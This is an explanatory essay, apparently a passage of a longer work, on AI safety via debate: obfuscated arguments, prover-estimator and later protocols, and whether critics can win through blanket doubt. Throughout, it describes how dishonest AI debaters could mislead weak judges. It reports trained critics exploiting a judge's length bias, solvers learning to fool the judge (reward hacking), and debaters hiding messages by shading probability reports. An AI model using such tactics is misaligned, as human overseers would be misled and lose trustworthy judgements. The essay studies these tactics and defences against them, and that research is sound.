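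The 2018 proposal included a proof that, with this kind of help, a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always tell which half contained the mistake. The rules put the burden of proof on the critic, so a wrong answer stands if the critic cannot find the false step.

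### The obfuscated arguments problem

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates they held between people, with human judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them. For example, they made debaters set out separate claims, to prevent evasive answers, and deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which claim to pursue, to prevent endless repetition.

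They had no remedy for one tactic. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, and it has four features:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that nobody is likely to find a false step by checking a few places.
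- Neither debater knows where the false steps are.

Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number has factors without finding them. It justifies the test with a two-step proof that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies such numbers correctly.

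The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues in two steps that RSA-2048 is prime: it has no prime factor smaller than X, and it has none larger than X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which, because reliably telling would let it factor RSA-2048, and no known method does that in a practical time. It can only reply that it is sure one of the steps is wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the primality test.

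The judge therefore sees nearly the same exchange whether the argument is sound or flawed. One debater presents a long argument and says it is unlikely to contain a mistake, and the other says it probably does but cannot point to one. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is sound, and almost always correct if it is flawed.

Suppose that a sound argument and a flawed one each have 1,000 steps, and that the flawed one contains a single false step. The judge initially thinks a given argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, checks ten of its steps at random, and finds them all correct. This would always happen with the sound argument and 99% of the time with the flawed one, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50% to only 50.25%. To have a 90% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 900 steps. Barnes and Christiano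 note that anyone who can make that many checks does not need a clever debate, because the debaters could write out everything and a checker could read it all.

They did not think RSA-2048 itself would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that searching a proof about primality tests for mistakes is much easier than factoring a huge number. Finding no mistake is therefore good evidence that the proof is sound, while finding no factor is only weak evidence that the number is prime.

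The researchers had no such solution for their physics debates. As far as they could tell, a debater could build a flawed argument that looked just like an honest one for each of their questions, which were about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long, and two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half finished. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim, which the researchers thought was unreasonable to expect.

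The problem also affects honest experts. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident, even if she can't write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. If she did write one, it might differ so much from her own way of thinking that she could not find a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could establish an argument only if it was small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes, and they believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

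### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) sets out debate rules for arguments short enough to write down in full. One debater writes out every step in a form that a person could judge. The critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step, so the judge's work stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only a little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and it can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

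These rules defeat the RSA-2048 trick. To show in checkable steps that the number has no factors, a debater would have to divide it by every candidate factor up to about 10^308 and write out each division, which no computer could do. If the debater skips them, the critic can point out the missing steps.

The same paper also covers questions on which people disagree. In one example, an AI reviewing the studies on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that it has a clear flaw. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with the prediction. A small sample is enough only if small errors in such predictions cannot change the final answer much. An average of many yes-or-no answers meets this condition because one wrong answer hardly changes it, but a test of whether the number of yes answers is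 odd or even does not, because one wrong answer reverses the result.

A full argument may also be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may learn shortcuts whose individual steps a person cannot judge. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000, the full argument has a million steps. The AI could instead write only its own 1,000 steps and expand one that the critic chooses, for a total of 2,000, but this works only if the critic can tell which step is false. Otherwise every step has to be expanded, and the total is back to a million.

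### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025; corrected July 2026) presents a protocol that keeps the shortcut but deals with hidden mistakes differently. One debater, the prover, defends an answer, and its critic, the estimator, says how probable each claim is instead of having to find a mistake. The prover then has to find an error in those probabilities.

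1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover receives a small starting reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims that together would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of true and false answers is.
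4. A random draw from those probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance determines what this implies for the main claim. If the result is higher than the estimator's earlier estimate and the prover said "too low", the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses the difference.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim in dispute, and the debate returns to step 2.
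6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the human judge decides it. The prover gains or loses the difference between the judge's answer and the estimate, again according to the direction it named.

The rewards grow each round, so an estimator that lies early and corrects itself later loses more from the correction than it gained from the lie.

Obfuscation no longer helps a dishonest prover. Suppose its argument needs 100 subclaims to be true, but one is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator says that the main claim is certainly false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with a 1% chance for each. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. The prover then picks a subclaim and says that the estimated 99% chance of it being true is too low. This has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so on average the prover gains nothing.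 Saying "too high" is no better.

These rules move the burden of proof from the critic to the prover, the debater making the claim. If nobody can find the flaw, the prover earns no reward, whereas under the earlier rules the critic lost.

### Completeness, soundness and stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can guarantee itself a certain average reward, however the estimator plays, if it knows the right answers to the question and all its subclaims and has a suitable way to split the question. Soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot do as well. For any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator with comparable computing power can hold the prover's average reward close to that guaranteed amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

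To do this, the estimator needs only estimates that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. The proof builds them by having the prover look for errors, correcting the estimates wherever it finds one, and repeating until it finds no more.

That procedure needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds one. The proof's limit on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims in each split, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The 100 subclaims in the examples here are therefore an illustration and not a practical design.

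The guarantee also requires the two debaters to be similar. When a reader asked in 2025 what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator did not, Irving replied that the guarantee would not hold if the prover were a very different or stronger model.

An honest prover also needs a stable argument, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. A split into subclaims has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all 100 subclaims being true, a 1% chance of error in each can be enough to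 make the conclusion wrong every time, so ρ is 100.

The table compares an argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true with one that needs any 51. The first fails most often when errors never coincide, because then one subclaim or another is nearly always false. The second fails most often when errors come 50 at a time.

| Confidence in each subclaim | All 100 needed, independent errors | All 100 needed, worst pattern | 51 needed, independent errors | 51 needed, worst pattern |
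|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 37% | 0% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 0% | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 60% | almost 0% | 0% | 97% | 20% |

If an argument needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, and we are 99% confident in each, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of holding (0.99^100), assuming independent errors. An argument that needs only a bare majority of them is nearly certain to hold, and is still likely to hold if we are only 60% confident in each.

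### Why some true arguments lose

Even if all 100 subclaims in the earlier argument are true, a dishonest estimator can give the same estimates as before, that the main claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true. The prover knows that every subclaim is true, but it can only point out that the estimate for one of them is one percentage point too low.

The reward for that is small. If the designers set the protocol up for arguments with a ρ of 4 and the prover splits the claim once before the judge decides, the starting reward is 1/16.

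| Prover's argument | Estimator | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True, and stable enough | Honest | 0.0625 |
| True, supported by two-thirds of studies | Says the claim is certainly false | At least 0.25 |
| True, needs all 100 subclaims | Says the claim is certainly false | 0.01 |
| False, with a flaw nobody can find | Honest | 0 |

In the second row the estimator has to be wrong about some studies by at least a quarter, and the prover collects the difference, so the estimator does best by being honest. In the third row the estimator loses only 0.01 by lying instead of 0.0625, so lying is a net gain. The honest prover ends up with almost as little as the dishonest one in the last row.

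The designers could raise the limit to a ρ of 100, and the honest prover would then win. But the reward for a correct answer would fall to 1/10,000, and training would need a huge number of debates to detect such a small difference.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this result deliberately. Their protocol cannot tell true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, so they err on the side of safety and let both lose. In effect the rule is a checkability penalty, meaning that a judge gives less credit, or none, to a claim it cannot check. They argue that one should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. The prover needs only one stable argument for its conclusion, even if others are unstable, and training rewards it for looking for one.

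This defence is stronger for empirical questions than for mathematics. One false step invalidates a long mathematical proof, yet mathematicians rightly accept many long proofs. The researchers suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for less exact subclaims.

### What the July 2026 correction changed

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who became co-authors, found and fixed an error in the first version of the main theorem. The error was in the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given how the earlier ones turned out. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own.

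The difference matters because many papers can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, so 17 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If each paper has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of whether the others are wrong, the chance that 17 or more are wrong is about one in 5,000. If 10% is only each paper's chance of being wrong considered alone, the chance of a reversal can be as high as 39%. Lee worried about this kind of shared error in research on secondhand smoke, because smokers who hide their habit could bias many studies in the same direction.

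Roughly speaking, mistakes can pile up under a limit on marginal errors but not under a limit on conditional errors. The corrected definition is therefore stricter, and an argument that met the old one may fail it.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, under the first definition, a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence behind them. They also acknowledged that a judge given three pieces of evidence may not be able to tell whether the pieces are independent.

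### How much of the 2020 problem remains

Beth Barnes, who had led the 2020 work with Christiano, praised the mathematics in a comment on the 2025 post but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She read the stability condition as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that depend on every step. She thought the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 report. The 2020 team had always known that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but they wanted to separate the honest ones from the others.

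Barnes was also unsure how common the problem is. She thought it plausible that her 2020 recipe for making obfuscated arguments would not work for every claim. The recipe was to keep adding claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and about 50% likely to be true if it were wrong. She suspected that the honest debaters in her experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

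Experiments have not settled whether debate works when nobody can check the arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite some positive signs that debate improves judges' accuracy on standard datasets, from studies that used language models as debaters and judges. Irving replied to Barnes that experiments since the original proposal had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Debate would do well on a dataset of short questions whose wrong answers have easily found flaws, but that would not test the uncheckable arguments that worry its designers.

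### The protocol of October 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the probability estimates with a simpler choice. At each level, the prover splits its claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. The critic first checks how sensitive the split is, using the same measure ρ. If ρ is above a limit fixed in advance, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks one subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most, and the debate continues from there until it reaches a claim the human judge can decide. The critic needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not whether any of them is true.

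In the paper's example, an AI does social science research, and a claim counts as true if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, the prover must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so a critic who picks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misdescribed one. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper would be enough to reverse the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50. The critic can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the prover loses even if the count is correct. The critic cannot win merely by asserting this, because whether an argument is too sensitive can be calculated.

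The chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level, so over d levels it is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and a ρ of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a wrong answer, and 293 debates have at least a 99% chance. Checking everything would mean examining 99^3, or 970,299, basic claims. An honest prover who stays within the limit never loses, so one loss shows that the prover gave a wrong answer or broke the rules.

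The new protocol covers the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate, but with stronger guarantees. The earlier guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular question, while the new guarantee holds for each one. Honesty is also now each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, so developers would have to keep retraining the estimator as the prover changed. The researchers expect the new protocol to be easier to train, but they have only proved theorems and have not run experiments.

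They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but cannot look inside their reasoning. For an argument with three levels, a ρ of at least 4 at every split, and no two basic claims the same, the critic and judge together must examine at least 52 basic claims (0.8 × 4^3, rounded up) to be right nine times in ten. They call their protocol instance-optimal because, for each particular argument, the amount of checking it requires matches the lower limit, apart from modest factors.

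The limit is severe for arguments that need every step. In the calculation with 1,048,576 steps, ρ is only 2 at each halving, but over 20 halvings these factors multiply to 2^20, which is the total number of steps. The critic and judge would have to examine most of the calculation, so the debate would save them almost nothing. The 2018 proof avoided this problem only by assuming that the critic could find the false half by itself.

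The black-box assumption leaves some room for improvement. In July 2026 Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi published a method that uses a single prover and no debate. It works if the calculation can tolerate some wrong answers, or if the source of the answers has a certain algebraic structure. Li and colleagues doubt that methods that rely on such structure could apply to human judgement, because they would require reading the "code" that produces it. They also ask whether a critic that can solve the same problems as the prover could make better use of that ability.

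Barnes's comment from 2025 points to another possibility, a protocol that could establish whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one. The proof of the primality test and the false claim about factors are both long arguments that fail if they contain a single mistake. But debaters who know some mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, while nobody can quickly tell which range of numbers contains a factor. Such a protocol could therefore accept the proof and reject the claim about factors. Neither prover-estimator debate nor the October protocol makes that distinction.

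## Whether a dishonest AI debater could win by calling a true argument too complex to check

The debate protocols of 2025 and 2026 stop a dishonest debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, but they do so by refusing credit to some true arguments too. A dishonest critic could try to exploit this against any long argument by admitting that it had found no mistake, but claiming that the argument was so long that it must contain one and that nobody could check it. A judge cannot simply ignore this blanket doubt, because an honest critic of an obfuscated argument has to say the same thing, as Barnes and Christiano observed.

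### What it costs to reject uncheckable claims

If 100 claims are too complex for the judge to check, and 50 are true and 50 false, the judge cannot tell them apart. It can either accept them all, including 50 falsehoods, or reject them all, including 50 truths. In the table, the penalty is 9 for accepting a falsehood and 1 for rejecting a truth.

| False claims in 100 | Cost of accepting all | Cost of rejecting all | Cost of rejecting all, if the opposite answer then wins |
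|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| 20 | 180 | 80 | 720 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| 5 | 45 | 95 | 855 |

With errors weighted this way, rejecting everything is the better policy whenever more than one claim in ten is false. A judge that suspects its debaters bluff fairly often therefore has good reason to penalize arguments it can't check.

Debaters will respond to the rule, however. Once the judge rejects every uncheckable claim, dishonest debaters gain nothing by making them, and the number of false ones might fall from 50 in 100 to 5. The judge would then reject 95 true claims to stop 5 false ones, for a loss of 95, when accepting all 100 would bring a loss of 45. But if the judge relaxed the rule, the false claims would return and the loss would rise to 450. The rule can therefore be worth keeping even when nearly every claim it blocks is true.

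Honest debaters bear that burden, though they can reduce it by looking for a more robust argument. For a computer program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supplying many tests, so that the case for the program holds even if the critic doubts each individual test.

A more serious problem is who decides that a claim is uncheckable. Suppose a judge could check 70 of 100 true claims with the debaters' help. It would reject 30 true claims if it tried to check each one and rejected only those it couldn't check, but all 100 if it took the critic's word that none could be checked.

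The judge can also treat blanket doubt as evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose half of all arguments are sound, and critics find the flaw in 80% of the flawed ones. Truthful critics can offer only blanket doubt against a sound argument, but they offer it against only 20% of flawed ones. Hearing it should therefore raise the judge's confidence in the argument from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or 83%. If accepting a flawed argument is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the judge needs 90% confidence to accept, so critics would have to find the flaw in at least eight of every nine flawed arguments. A dishonest debater can prevent this inference by using only arguments whose flaws nobody can find. Critics then reply to every argument with blanket doubt, so it is no evidence either way.

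### When rejecting one answer means accepting the other

So far a rejected claim has just gone unused, as when an AI proposes a scientific result and the judge declines to rely on it. In many debates, though, the question has two possible answers, each debater defends one, and the judge must pick a winner. Suppose the question is whether a food additive harms people. The honest debater needs a long argument to show that it does, and if the judge rejects that argument as uncheckable, the debater arguing that the additive is harmless wins without having shown anything. The British newspaper that took a non-significant result from IARC to mean that passive smoking did not cause cancer also treated unproven harm as no harm.

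The last column of the table gives each rejected truth the same weight as an accepted falsehood, which is 9. With 50 false claims in 100, rejecting everything now scores as badly as accepting everything, and with fewer false claims it scores worse, so caution no longer justifies the penalty on complexity. The two mistakes may still do unequal damage, since leaving a harmful additive on sale is probably worse than banning a harmless one. That is a reason to set the burden of proof separately for each question rather than penalise complexity in all of them.

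The judge could instead have a third verdict, "undecided". Its effect depends on the scoring. If a win is worth 1 point, a loss 0 and an undecided debate half a point to each side, a dishonest debater that would otherwise lose gains half a point by spreading doubt. If neither side scores in an undecided debate, the dishonest debater gains nothing, but the honest one still misses the point its argument deserved. Someone must also decide what happens to the additive in the meantime. As with medicines and cigarettes, the burden of proof then falls on whoever wants to change the status quo.

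### Blanket doubt under three judging rules

A judge that distrusts complex arguments in general will be less confident in any claim it finds hard to follow. Suppose the evidence would make the judge 70% confident in the true answer, but it subtracts 25 percentage points when the critic remarks that the argument has a thousand steps. The true answer falls to 45% and loses, and the critic has risked nothing because its remark was accurate.

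The honest debater can also call its opponent's case too complex to check if that case is long, so the shorter case will tend to win. Training with a judge who accepts this complaint would teach debaters to prefer a simple wrong answer to a complicated right one. It would also defeat obfuscated arguments, which have to be long.

A judge can instead require every objection to name a flaw. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe rules of this kind that they tried with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019. Each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and could object to parts of the other's argument. The other debater then conceded or challenged each objection. The next round covered one challenged objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate. If a critic could not show a flaw, the judge assumed that the argument was correct.

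If the critic must name a specific flaw and the debate is decided on that flaw, general doubt isn't enough to win, and a critic that invents a flaw loses if the judge rejects the objection. But the critic can choose which claim to attack. Suppose an argument makes 30 true claims. The judge would wrongly reject each of 29 claims 2% of the time, and the last, which is confusing, 40% of the time. A critic that objects to a random claim wins about 3% of debates, while one that objects to the confusing claim wins 40%.

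The tobacco industry mostly raised specific objections, such as alleged misreporting, that took years to answer. The rule also lets obfuscated arguments win.

Debaters can also state probabilities, which the judge scores against what it finds. Barnes and Christiano adopted this method because having the judge pick the better answer rewarded exaggeration. If the honest debater calls a claim 98% likely and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest one looks better in the 98% of cases in which the claim is true. They therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. One such rule gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what turned out to be true. The dishonest debater then scores 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 lower when it is false, which is about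 0.09 lower on average.

The scoring penalizes a critic for strongly doubting a true step, but very little for slightly doubting each of many true steps. The next table uses a sound argument that needs all of its 100 steps. The honest debater says each step is certain, the critic gives each a lower probability, and the judge checks a few at random.

| Critic's probability for each step | Implied chance that all 100 steps hold | Critic's loss if the judge checks 1 step | Critic's loss if the judge checks 10 |
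|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically 0 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The critic can make a true conclusion look almost impossible while losing only 0.05 from its score. If the score is its only reward, the critic still does slightly better by dropping its doubts. But if developers also give a point to the debater whose answer the judge accepts, the critic can gain much more than it loses by raising small doubts. A dishonest estimator in prover-estimator debate can do something similar, with a similarly small loss, against an argument that depends on every step.

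The judge could penalize blanket doubt against a sound argument more heavily by checking one step and multiplying the loss by 100. However, the honest critic of an obfuscated argument with one false step would also be penalized in 99 debates out of 100, and would recover its losses only when the judge happened to check the false step. The scoring is fair on average, but training would need very many debates to learn from such a rare event.

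### What recent experiments show about critics and weak judges

None of the debate experiments considered here tested blanket doubt, where a critic admits it has found no flaw but complains that the argument is too complex. In most cases, someone could also check the answers. But the experiments do show how critics behave when a weak judge decides their reward.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closest to testing this. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The solver received the share of votes in its favour and the critic received the rest, so the critic could gain against a correct solution only by misleading the judge.

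In early runs the critic's comments grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long texts. The researchers then penalised critics for exceeding a length limit, which worked for limits of up to 150 words. With the limit in place, accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a solver trained without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers. The critic's main benefit was that the judge could still tell right solutions from wrong ones late in training. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge and its accuracy declined.

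Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge by default unless designers restrict them. They report that in a parallel experiment by Wells and others, solvers improved but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. This is good evidence that training can produce a critic that objects to arguments whether or not they are sound. But in the early runs the critic won by writing long comments, and a judge that favors long texts might not penalize an argument for being long. A word limit also wouldn't stop a critic from casting general doubt on an argument, which takes only one sentence.

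Critics did little harm when nothing rewarded them for objecting. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles without further training. One model proposed an answer, a critic was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged the answer. In comparison sessions, the proposer defended its answer and no critic replied.

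In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that averages how well it recognises right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, but it rejected about the same share of right answers. If the judges had been giving in to empty objections, they would have rejected more right answers.

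In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was hardly better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the proposed answer much less often once a critic had spoken. The judge summarised the critic's disagreement as evidence without testing it. Blanket doubt would work best against a judge like this, which will not discover that an objection is empty. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

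Elasky and colleagues consider wrongly rejecting an answer less serious than wrongly accepting one, because a wrong rejection only withholds reward from good work. That is true of their programming problems, but it would not be true of a question with two possible answers, where rejecting the right answer means accepting the wrong one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges gained more from debate than AI judges. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debated an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Before reading a debate, 41.3% of the people chose the true statement. Afterwards 57.6% did, so about two in five still chose the false one. When a single AI adviser argued for one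 answer, people did no better than before. The percentages suggest that the main result comes from about 90 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Among the AI judges in the same experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance might explain (p = 0.068).

The order of speaking also matters. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, four AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion before a weaker AI judge. When debaters took turns, the one that spoke second had a significant advantage. A critic that responds to a finished argument is in the same position unless the rules allow a reply. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the solver made up for a weaker judge during training. Elasky and colleagues, who did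 no training, found that replies made no measurable difference.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an experiment that trained AIs on prover-estimator games. The agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information. An exploited estimator is the opposite problem from a critic that wins by doubting everything, but the result suggests that training may not produce the capable estimator that the proofs show to exist.

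### Accurate statements that mislead a judge

A debater can cast doubt on a whole argument using only accurate statements. For example, the debater can say that the argument has a thousand steps, nobody has checked them all, and one false step would invalidate it. These statements are equally true of a sound argument and a flawed one.

Barnes and colleagues reported that in their 2019 experiments with human debaters, the dishonest debater often broke a physics problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who could only attack single claims had no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by also asking, in every round, whose answer the statements so far supported. The honest debater could choose that question as the point in dispute. If the dishonest debater cast doubt on the whole argument, the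 honest one could use the question to point out that an argument's length does not favour either answer.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a subtler version in a mathematical model. A debater reports a probability at each step of a long calculation, and the judge upholds a challenge only if the report is wrong by more than a set margin. The debater can therefore shift all its reports slightly in one direction without breaking any rule or making the verdict wrong. The reports then carry a hidden message about some other matter, and the message can contain more information in a longer debate. As a partial remedy, they propose that the opponent also check for small deviations that persist over several rounds.

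Holland and colleagues do not show that shading leads to a wrong verdict, so their model is weaker evidence than the physics debates that blanket doubt is dangerous. Their remedy is more useful here, because thin doubt is also a small, persistent deviation. If a critic has rated every step 95% likely to be true and the judge has checked 200 steps over many debates, about ten should have been false. If none was, the critic was either very unlucky (a chance of about one in 30,000) or not stating its real belief. A critic that rates every step at 99% is harder to catch, because the judge would need about 460 checks without finding a false step before the chance of that happening by luck fell to one in a hundred.

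### Four ways to make empty objections costly

Barnes and Christiano called their small deduction against endless repetition a recursion payment. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will accept the deduction to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses which claim to pursue. If both will, one of them is picked at random to choose.

Debaters lose points for pressing an objection, a penalty the Data Quality Act never imposed. Both debaters can bear that loss equally well, whereas a cigarette company can spend more on a dispute than a university can. But the penalty discourages objections that are unlikely to succeed, whether or not they are honest. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and pressing an objection loses 0.05. An honest critic facing 100 steps with one hidden flaw has a 1% chance of picking the flawed step at random, so it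 would expect to gain only 0.01 points by objecting and should give up. A dishonest critic that has found a true claim the judge would reject 40% of the time would expect to gain 0.4 points, so it should object.

The honest debater can also end up paying for an examination of its own claim, because a critic can deny the claim and decline to pay. It would be fairer to charge whoever raises the doubt and refund the payment if the objection succeeds.

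Developers could instead have independent experts, with far more time than the judge, audit a random sample of disputed arguments, as the Health Effects Institute did with the air-pollution studies. This would show how often the penalty rejects true arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can tell when training has failed because the prover's average reward falls below a known level. The reward alone does not show whether the prover was wrong or had a true argument that was too delicate for the rules. If auditors examined 200 rejected arguments and found 30 false, the estimated share of false arguments would be 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. If accepting a false argument is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, the penalty would then be just about justified.

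Developers could also penalize a critic when the audit showed its doubt to be unfounded. If auditors check one debate in 50 and a successful doubt earns 1 point, the penalty must exceed 50 points to deter unfounded doubts. Audits cannot help with arguments that nobody could check, however much effort they put in.

Auditors should probably vote before they discuss a question. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%. But on panels of similar judges that discussed the question, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did.

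Equal burdens would make the critic defend an answer of its own. The 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues required both debaters to make a positive case, partly because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack. Under such rules, a judge that discounts uncheckable claims must discount them on both sides, and the debater for "harmless" has to show that the additive is harmless. Philip Morris would have had to make a case that secondhand smoke was safe, which would have been difficult given the results from its German laboratory. Both sides should have to meet the same standard of probability, not proof. Equal burdens do not help when the wrong answer has a short, plausible case and the right answer has a long one.

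Debate rules could also make a critic say what result would satisfy it, and lose the point if that result came in. The 2019 team's cross-examination could enforce this. It lets a debater question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made a statement, so the copy knows nothing of the later debate. The honest debater could ask several copies of the critic which checks would settle the matter. The copies should name much the same checks if the critic's worry is real, and would probably contradict each other if it was improvising.

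The critic may respond by naming a test that hardly any true argument could pass, such as a check of all thousand steps. Philip Morris's 2.0 threshold was such a test. The judge therefore has to consider how often true arguments and false ones would each pass the proposed test. The sensitivity limit in the October 2026 protocol is also a test fixed in advance, though some true arguments fail it.

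Equal burdens of proof and a stated test take little effort, and they are most directly useful against blanket doubt. The audit takes much more, but it is the only way to find out that the judge was rejecting mostly true arguments. Recursion payments are best kept for their original purpose of ending repetition.

### Signs of bad faith that a transcript would lack

The most damning evidence about the tobacco companies came from papers they had not meant to publish. The public could read the industry's attacks on Hirayama and TASSC's press releases, but not the 1981 memorandum that accepted his findings, the files on who had set up TASSC, or the plan for Fontham's data. A judge reading a debate transcript likewise sees only what the debaters chose to say.

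Some warning signs of this tactic were public, and similar ones could appear in a debate transcript. A judge can notice when a critic asks for more each time the other side meets its request, as happened in Congress with the air-pollution studies. A judge can also notice when a critic exempts its own case from the standard it demands, as the Shelby Amendment exempted company research.

Knowing a debater's incentives does not help the judge, because both debaters are rewarded for winning. The quality of an argument is not a good guide to sincerity either. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models won more often when they defended positions that matched their own earlier answers. But when another AI compared the arguments directly, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the models' earlier answers, particularly for clarity and relevance.

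Developers can look for intent in a debater's private reasoning, a kind of source that the public lacked for decades. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, each debater wrote out reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent saw. A developer who reads such reasoning might find an equivalent of the 1981 memorandum. The developer might also find nothing, because a critic can learn a winning habit in training without planning to. The critic whose comments kept growing, for example, may not have intended to exploit the judge's bias.

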